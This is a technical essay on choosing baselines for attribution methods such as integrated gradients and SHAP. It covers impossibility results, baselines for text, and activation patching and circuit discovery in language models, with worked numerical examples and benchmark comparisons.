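Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for many features. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy gives the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, and they bound its size by how strongly the model curves. They see it as a fault in the axioms that different methods satisfying them tend towards the same answer. The result is reassuring for someone using a nearly linear model, because the attributions then reveal the local slopes.

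Their bound assumes that a small change in the model's outputs changes the attributions only slightly. IG violates this assumption, since a ripple too small to noticeably change the output can still have a steep gradient along the path. But the calculation for one feature extends directly to IG with many features, because a limit on curvature also limits how much the gradient can change along the path.

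### A local question about a distant comparison

Another reply is that Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods describe a model's local behavior, which the methods were never meant to do. On the contrastive view, an attribution compares the input with a baseline that may be far from it, so it need not predict the effect of small changes to the input.

In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), attributions are meant to differ from local effects. In its example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), IG gives x an attribution of 1 at x = 2, where small changes in x don't change the output. That attribution would be a false alarm in a local test for spurious features.

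Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that no complete method can avoid such cases. They consider requiring a method to give zero attribution to any feature that has no effect near the input. Suppose a model with two features returns 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, and that x₁ is well above 0 at the input and below 0 at the baseline. Neither feature has any effect near the input, so both would get zero, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. A user therefore has to choose between a method that divides the whole difference in output among the features and one that reports only local effects.

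This reply defends the methods well but does little to defend how people use them. Recourse is a local question, and a refused applicant is likely to read the attributions as advice. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses SHAP values to predict what would happen to a patient if a highlighted feature changed.

Choosing baselines near the input is a partial remedy, because the theorem doesn't apply when every baseline lies inside the neighbourhood. With a baseline of 4 in the one-feature example, both rising models get an attribution of 1 and both falling models get −1, whatever their outputs at 0. Comparing a refused applicant with applicants who were only just approved can have the same advantage if their features are similar. But a nearby baseline cannot explain a saturated prediction, because the output hardly changes between the baseline and the input.

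### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. For example, one can reduce the debt in an applicant's input to see whether the risk score falls, or change a mark on an X-ray to see whether the prediction changes.

The number of runs a direct test needs depends on how common the behaviour in question is. Suppose that changing a feature noticeably alters the prediction in 5 percent of the neighbourhood. Sixty randomly chosen points would all miss this region with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Sixty runs take about as much computation as IG. But if the region made up only one part in 10,000 of the neighbourhood, the same reliability would require about 30,000 runs. Direct tests have the same basic limit as explanations, because a finite number of runs cannot rule out odd behaviour at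 untried points.

Testing a model directly requires access to it, which a refused applicant rarely has, and an idea of what to test. The developers of the chemistry network in the 2017 paper did not suspect that it treated different atoms alike until they saw the attributions. A photograph with 150,528 input values also has too many features to test one at a time. Attributions can suggest which features to test, and the user can then check the suggestion by running the model. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, and object mainly to relying on them where a wrong conclusion would do serious harm.

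### Features that help the model but do not predict the outcome

Running the model doesn't help a user answer questions about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but improve a model's predictions. IG, SHAP, LIME and plain gradients can all give these variables non-zero importance.

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the same noise. The best model is F = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts the noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2), and IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and −2. The second sensor gets a large attribution even though its reading alone contains no information about the signal.

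The attribution correctly shows that the model uses the second sensor. But it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which measurements are related to the outcome, and no choice of baseline would fix this in general. In this linear model, the second sensor gets zero attribution only when its baseline value equals its reading. This is a reason to be careful with attributions in medicine and science, where people often hope to learn about a disease or a physical process from a network trained to predict it.

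### Rankings of correlated features

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated and training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

A ranking of features is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which requires attributions to add up to a difference in output.

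To prove this, suppose one training run produces a model that gives more importance to income than to the debt-to-income ratio, and another produces a model that does the opposite. Faithfulness requires ranking the two features in opposite orders for the two models, but stability requires the same order for both. A tie would avoid the conflict, but completeness rules out ties.

The theorem matters little in practice unless training produces such models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent of them. For a pair of correlated features in a well-known breast cancer dataset, the order differed between training runs 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

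The estimates of how much one correlated feature will dominate another are less reliable. For models built from a sequence of small decision trees, the predicted ratio between the two features' importances is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.95 the formula gives 10.26, but the measured ratio was only 2.16 for trees with a single split. The impossibility theorem does not depend on this formula.

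The assumptions have almost nothing in common with those of Bilodeau and colleagues:

| | Bilodeau and colleagues | Caraker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants to know | How one model behaves near one input | Which features matter overall, across training runs |
| Conditions on the method | Complete and linear attributions | None beyond giving each feature an importance |
| Role of the baseline | Must have weight outside the neighbourhood | None |
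| Condition on the models | Can differ far from the input while agreeing nearby | Can rank correlated features in opposite orders |

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can conclude from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. IG satisfies both, so the two properties are compatible. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless describe the theorem as a proof that they cannot coexist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly presents it as a conflict between desirable properties.

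The 2026 theorem also does not show that the attributions for any single model are wrong. If two features are nearly identical in the data, one training run might produce F = x₁ and another F = x₂. These models make nearly the same predictions. A method that gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second is correct for both. The ranking changes between runs because the models differ, and changing the baseline would not alter that.

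Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models (they recommend at least 25), averages the size of each feature's SHAP values, and reports a tie when it cannot separate correlated features. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features help predict an outcome. It is the wrong choice for explaining a bank's decision to a refused applicant, because the bank used only one of those models, and that model may rely on income even if DASH reports a tie between income and a correlated feature.

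## Baselines for text and for the inside of language models

An image network accepts any pixel value between black and white, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and integrated gradients (IG) treats these numbers as the features. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions to its numbers. Only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary correspond to text, so a baseline may not correspond to any text, and the points between the baseline and the sentence almost never do.

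One such baseline is the all-zero embedding, which Sundararajan and colleagues defended by arguing that unimportant words tend to have small embeddings. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in IG's attributions and suggests that zero may not suit word embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists other candidates, including the average embedding and the mask token, which replaces hidden words when some models are trained. Another common choice is the padding token, which fills out shorter sentences when a model processes sentences of different lengths together.

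### Paths near real words

In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) kept the padding token as the baseline but changed the path. They argued that gradients are unreliable at points far from any word embedding because the model was not trained on such points.

Discretized IG starts at the word and picks an anchor from its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It adjusts any of the anchor's numbers that fall outside the range between the word and the baseline, so that no number reverses direction along the path. The adjusted anchor becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the original anchor's neighbours. Because of the adjustments, the points lie near words, not exactly on them. On film reviews from the SST2 dataset, the average distance to the nearest word was 0.227, compared with 0.344 for the straight line.

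Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of reviews, and Discretized IG did better than IG in eight of the nine combinations. But on one dataset, picking anchors at random from the whole vocabulary gave most of the benefit of searching for neighbouring words. IG scored −0.446 on a test where lower is better, random anchors scored −0.834, and the best version of the method scored −0.878.

Enguehard (2023) repeated the comparison in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, using both the padding token and the mask token as baselines. The table shows comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST2. This measures how much removing the 20% of words with the highest attributions lowers the probability of the predicted label, so higher is better.

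| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 |

Changing the baseline improved IG about three times as much as changing the path did. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, Discretized IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG when the baseline was the padding token, but lower when it was the mask token.

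Enguehard also reports log-odds, a test that replaces words instead of removing them. Those scores are harder to compare between the two sets of results because the test's replacement token probably changed along with the baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds score for the model BERT on SST2 changed from −0.454 to −0.263.

Enguehard's method, Sequential IG, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real value and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. By completeness, each word's total is the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. With enough steps, the method gives the same ranking as masking each word in turn, which takes one model run per word and no gradients. This helps explain its high scores, since comprehensiveness is also measured by removing words from the sentence. But the method can miss a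 word when another word alone is enough to keep the output high.

### No token works best everywhere

Enguehard prefers the mask token to the padding token because the padding token doesn't acquire a meaning in training, so its embedding could lie close to that of a particular word. The mask token replaces many different words during training, so its embedding should be about equally close to each of theirs.

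Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found the opposite. They compared four baselines on four collections of texts, using a model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). The mask token was consistently the worst baseline. Zeros, padding and the average embedding were about equally good, and the differences were small overall. They chose zeros mainly because the model's output at that baseline was closest to zero, which is the criterion from 2017.

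The two papers may disagree because they used different tasks, since a model's response to a row of mask tokens may depend on the task it was later trained for. Both papers tested versions of RoBERTa, so the type of model does not explain the disagreement. A developer who wants to use one of these baselines would have to test it on the specific model, and the test would need a way of removing words.

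*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked text, and argues that the path from this token to a word follows a direction the model learned well in training. Both endpoints appear in training, though the points between them match no token. The paper also notes that autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, have no such trained baseline. GPT-2, for example, has no mask token. For these models, researchers often compare two real prompts instead, especially to explain the models' internal units.

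### Replacing one activation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its output. They often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately.

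Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the example of a model that continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The contrasting prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". To measure how much one component contributes to this choice, a researcher can use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
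2. Run it on the contrasting prompt and record the component's activation, which is its output.
3. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace that one activation with the recorded value.
4. Measure how far the preference has changed.

Each component, and each connection (or edge) between components, needs its own run. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, already has 32,491 edges.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate, the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the preference at the first prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extended the method to edges.

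Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference from a baseline, and this product fails under saturation just as it does for pixels. Suppose a unit's activation z is 4 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular, and the preference for "are" is min(z, 3) − 2. The preference is 1 for "keys" and −1 for "key", so patching z from 4 to 1 changes it by −2. But the preference is flat at z = 4, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates no effect.

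Integrating the gradient corrects this. Between z = 1 and z = 4, the slope is 1 for two thirds of the interval and 0 for the rest, so it averages 2/3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −2, the exact effect. Completeness guarantees an exact answer whenever only one unit changes and everything else that feeds into the later computation stays fixed.

### Two ways to integrate

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, move the activations themselves along a straight line, using ten steps. Their units are features that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations, chosen because people can interpret them more easily than single neurons. They found that a single gradient was accurate for most features in a small model, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integration helped considerably. The amount of computation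 grows with the number of layers, because units that feed into one another need separate calculations.

Hanna and colleagues avoid that extra computation in their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They run the model on five blends of the two prompts' embeddings and average the gradients. For each edge, they multiply this average by the total change in the activation it carries.

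The shortcut does not satisfy completeness. An internal activation may not change at a constant rate as the prompts blend, but the formula assumes that it does. Suppose the activation is α² at position α on the path and the output is the square of the activation, so both go from 0 to 1. The average gradient of the output with respect to the activation is 2/3, so the method gives 2/3 however many steps it uses, while the true change is 1. Moving the activation itself in a straight line gives the correct value of 1.

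The shortcut still found better circuits than a single gradient did. Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit by keeping its edges and replacing everything else with activations from the contrasting prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model, and 0 means it behaves like the model on the contrasting prompt. On the task with "keys" and "key", attribution patching found nothing useful with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG ranked highly. On a task about the names of categories, the attribution patching circuit was only halfway to the full model's behaviour at 2,000 edges, while the circuit from one version of EAP-IG matched the full model.

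Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP-IG's total error in estimating the effects of patching was not consistently lower, but that it was better at identifying the few most important edges. On a task about who receives an object, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching passed 0.8.

### Four replacements for an activation

A researcher can also choose a replacement without using a contrasting prompt. Marks and colleagues set a feature to zero when they have only one prompt, and others use the unit's average over a dataset. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the constant that keeps the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over a task's prompts.

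Each of these is a baseline for the unit, and they give different answers about the same computation. In the example with "keys" and "key", suppose that half the prompts have plural subjects, and that the optimal constant minimises the squared error in the preference:

| Replacement | Value of z | Preference for "are" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Contrasting prompt | 1 | −1 | −2 |
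| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Optimal constant | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Apart from the sign, each number in the last column is the unit's IG attribution with that replacement as the baseline. These numbers also depend on the choice of prompts. If every subject in the dataset were plural, the average activation would be 4, and replacing the unit's activation with the average or the optimal constant would change nothing, even though the unit produces the preference for "are". This is because the unit would match its baseline, as a black pixel matches a black baseline image.

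Li and Janson argue for their constant by separating two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes information about the prompt, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Zero may put the model into a state that never arose in training, and a value from another prompt may wrongly indicate that the subject is singular. They want to measure only the effect of the deletion, so they choose the constant that does the least harm.

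They compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the loss from the optimal constant was 11 percent of the loss from zero, 33 percent of the loss from the average and 89 percent of the loss from a contrasting prompt. The optimal constant by definition does at least as well as zero or the average, but the sizes of these gaps suggest that much of the damage from zero does not come from lost information. Ranking the components by their loss from zero gave a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from contrasting prompts, compared with 0.825 for the average and 0.907 for the optimal constant.

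On the contrastive view, the false information in a contrasting prompt is useful. Someone who asks why the model chose "are" rather than "is" wants to know which components respond to whether the subject is singular or plural, and using a prompt with a singular subject as the baseline isolates them. Components that only establish that a verb should come next have similar activations in both prompts, so they get little credit. Removing information about the whole sentence would answer a broader question.

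Contrasting prompts are harder to construct for other behaviours. Li and Janson note that the two prompts usually have to match token for token except in a few places. *Beyond Patching* (2026) says that such pairs can be made for tasks built from templates but are much harder to find for natural text or multi-step reasoning.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding circuits on four tasks in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They kept between 0.1 and 100 percent of a model's edges and replaced the activations on the rest with those from contrasting prompts. At each size, they measured how far the circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7.

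EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average. On the task of naming the recipient, it scored 0.02 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.15 for a single gradient (lower is better). But both methods scored 0.03 for GPT-2, and on difficult science questions for Llama-3.1, the single gradient scored 0.18 and EAP-IG scored 0.22. Integrating over activations did worse than both on those questions, at 0.37.

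Mueller and colleagues also ran single-gradient patching with three replacements. The first three columns of the table show distances from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. For the last column, they trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the model's other edges, so higher is better.

| Replacement | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen-2.5, recipient | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
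|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Contrasting prompts look much better in the first column, but Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the test replaces edges with activations from contrasting prompts. Deletion tests on images have the same problem. Checking against the known circuit doesn't depend on replacing edges, and contrasting prompts came last of the three on that check. The margin is small and comes from one model, so this result is weak evidence for the average, but it shows that the large gap for GPT-2 is a poor reason to prefer contrasting prompts in general.

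The benchmark doesn't fully test Li and Janson's proposal either, because they learn the constants together with the circuit, whereas Mueller and colleagues learned the constants first to save computation. Li and Janson used their own procedure on GPT-2 small and found that replacing the excluded edges with optimal constants gave circuits of 1,000 edges 32 percent lower loss than using contrasting prompts and 62 percent lower loss than using averages.

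### Methods in use by late 2026

No single method has replaced EAP-IG. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still use it alongside the single gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the single gradient, applied to neurons, and cites that method's near state-of-the-art results on the benchmark, though those results were for edges. When Mueller and colleagues scored whole components with a single gradient, the distance for GPT-2 on the recipient task was 0.38, compared with 0.03 for edges, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

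*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports better benchmark results with a newer method, GIM, which addresses a kind of saturation inside attention heads. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the earlier tokens. If two tokens carry the same information and the head attends less to one, it attends more to the other, so the output hardly changes and both gradients can vanish. GIM changes the gradient of the step that divides attention to approximate the effect of disturbing several attention scores at once. It therefore depends on how the network is built, as DeepLIFT does.

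*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead keeps the ordinary gradient and adds a second-order correction for changes in the gradient. *Beyond Patching* looks for circuits without a contrasting prompt. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers often use a gradient method only to rank edges, then confirm the important ones by replacing their values. This second step corrects errors in the gradient estimate, but it also depends on a replacement value, and the survey warns that circuit discovery is sensitive to the choice of contrasting inputs.

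Zero sometimes has a clear meaning inside a model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses IG to explain how much attention a head gives to one token. The baseline sets all the head's attention scores to zero, which makes it attend equally to every available token. With ten tokens, each gets 0.1, so if the real attention to one of them is 0.7, the attributions add up to the difference, 0.6. Setting all the scores to any other single value would also produce equal attention.

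### The 2017 axioms for internal units

Implementation invariance cannot apply to internal units in its original form, because two equivalent networks may have different units or different numbers of them. A narrower version still makes sense if we treat a layer's activations as the inputs and the rest of the network as the function. If two networks have the same activations in that layer and compute the same function from there on, the units should get the same attributions.

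With this change, IG along a straight line between activations still satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry preservation and sensitivity. Linearity means, for example, that the attributions for the preference for "are" over "is" equal the attributions for the score of "are" minus those for the score of "is". Attribution patching with a single gradient violates sensitivity, as in the saturated unit example.

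Completeness applies to the units in one layer but not to a whole circuit. Suppose one unit passes its activation unchanged to a second, which passes it to the output. Replacing either activation changes the output by the full amount, so adding the two attributions would count the same effect twice. The attributions on a circuit diagram's components therefore do not divide the output among them, as pixel attributions do among pixels.

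The original axiom can still help with the choice of replacement. A programmer could add 5 to the activation of the unit that responds to "keys" and subtract 5 again before the next step, without changing the network's output for any prompt. The activations for plural and singular subjects would become 9 and 6. The contrasting value, the average and the optimal constant would also rise by 5, so replacing the activation with them would still change the preference by −2, −0.5 and −1 respectively. Replacing it with zero would change the preference by −8 instead of −3. Using zero therefore makes a unit's importance depend on an arbitrary constant in the implementation, unless something in the architecture gives zero a meaning, as it does for attention scores.
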